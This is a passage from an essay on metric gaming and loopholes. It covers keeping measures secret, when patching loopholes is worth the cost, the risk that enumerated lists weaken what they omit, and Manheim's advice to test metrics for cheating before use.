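Manheim points out that secrecy about a measure tends not to last, because people can infer what counts from who receives the rewards. It works best for measures that are used once and then replaced, such as exam questions. People must still know the goal, since pupils who don't know the subject of a test can't study for it. Choosing the measure after the event avoids leaks, but it delays feedback, and whoever chooses may favour friends. Manheim suggests publishing a list of possible measures beforehand and letting an uninvolved third party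 decide later which to drop or how to weight them.

### How long to go on patching

The argument for closing each loophole as it appears is that an open loophole rewards the people who use it and puts pressure on everyone else. In 2009, a swimmer who kept wearing an old suit was likely to lose to those who had switched. Closing a loophole can also be easy. California's vehicle code now requires the helmet to be on the rider's head. It also requires fastened straps and a fit without "excessive lateral or vertical movement", which rules out a few other ways around the law that riders might have tried.

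Closing a loophole saves only the difference between the harm it does and the harm done by whatever people switch to. Suppose a loophole costs an employer £50 a month for each employee who uses it. If those employees wouldn't switch to another loophole, closing it saves £50. If they would switch to one that costs her £45, closing it saves £5, and she still has to draft, explain and enforce the new clause. Patching is therefore most worthwhile where people have few other loopholes to try. A rider who dislikes helmets has few ways around a law that says the helmet must be worn on the head, while a hospital manager has many ways to game a four-hour target.

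A longer list can also weaken whatever it leaves out. In *Loopholes*, Chung and Fortnow examine an argument that some of America's founders made against adding a Bill of Rights to the Constitution. A legislator who lists the rights she knows about may lead later readers to think that a right she had never heard of doesn't exist. Under some conditions, she does better to list none. In their model, adding a sentence saying that the list is incomplete doesn't change the outcome. That is discouraging for officials like those who described their list of requirements for a proper hospital ward as a minimum, though a model about unknown rights may not apply to washing facilities and hot meals.

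Manheim recommends looking for loopholes before a metric comes into use. The designers imagine being measured by it, work out how they would cheat, and change the metric or add conditions. They then set dates for reviewing it, since behaviour will change. He warns against adding too many requirements. A school that counts teachers' hours in the classroom discourages them from planning lessons and consulting colleagues. Requiring a set number of hours for each of those too would fix that problem, but teachers could no longer spend their time on whatever would help their own pupils most.
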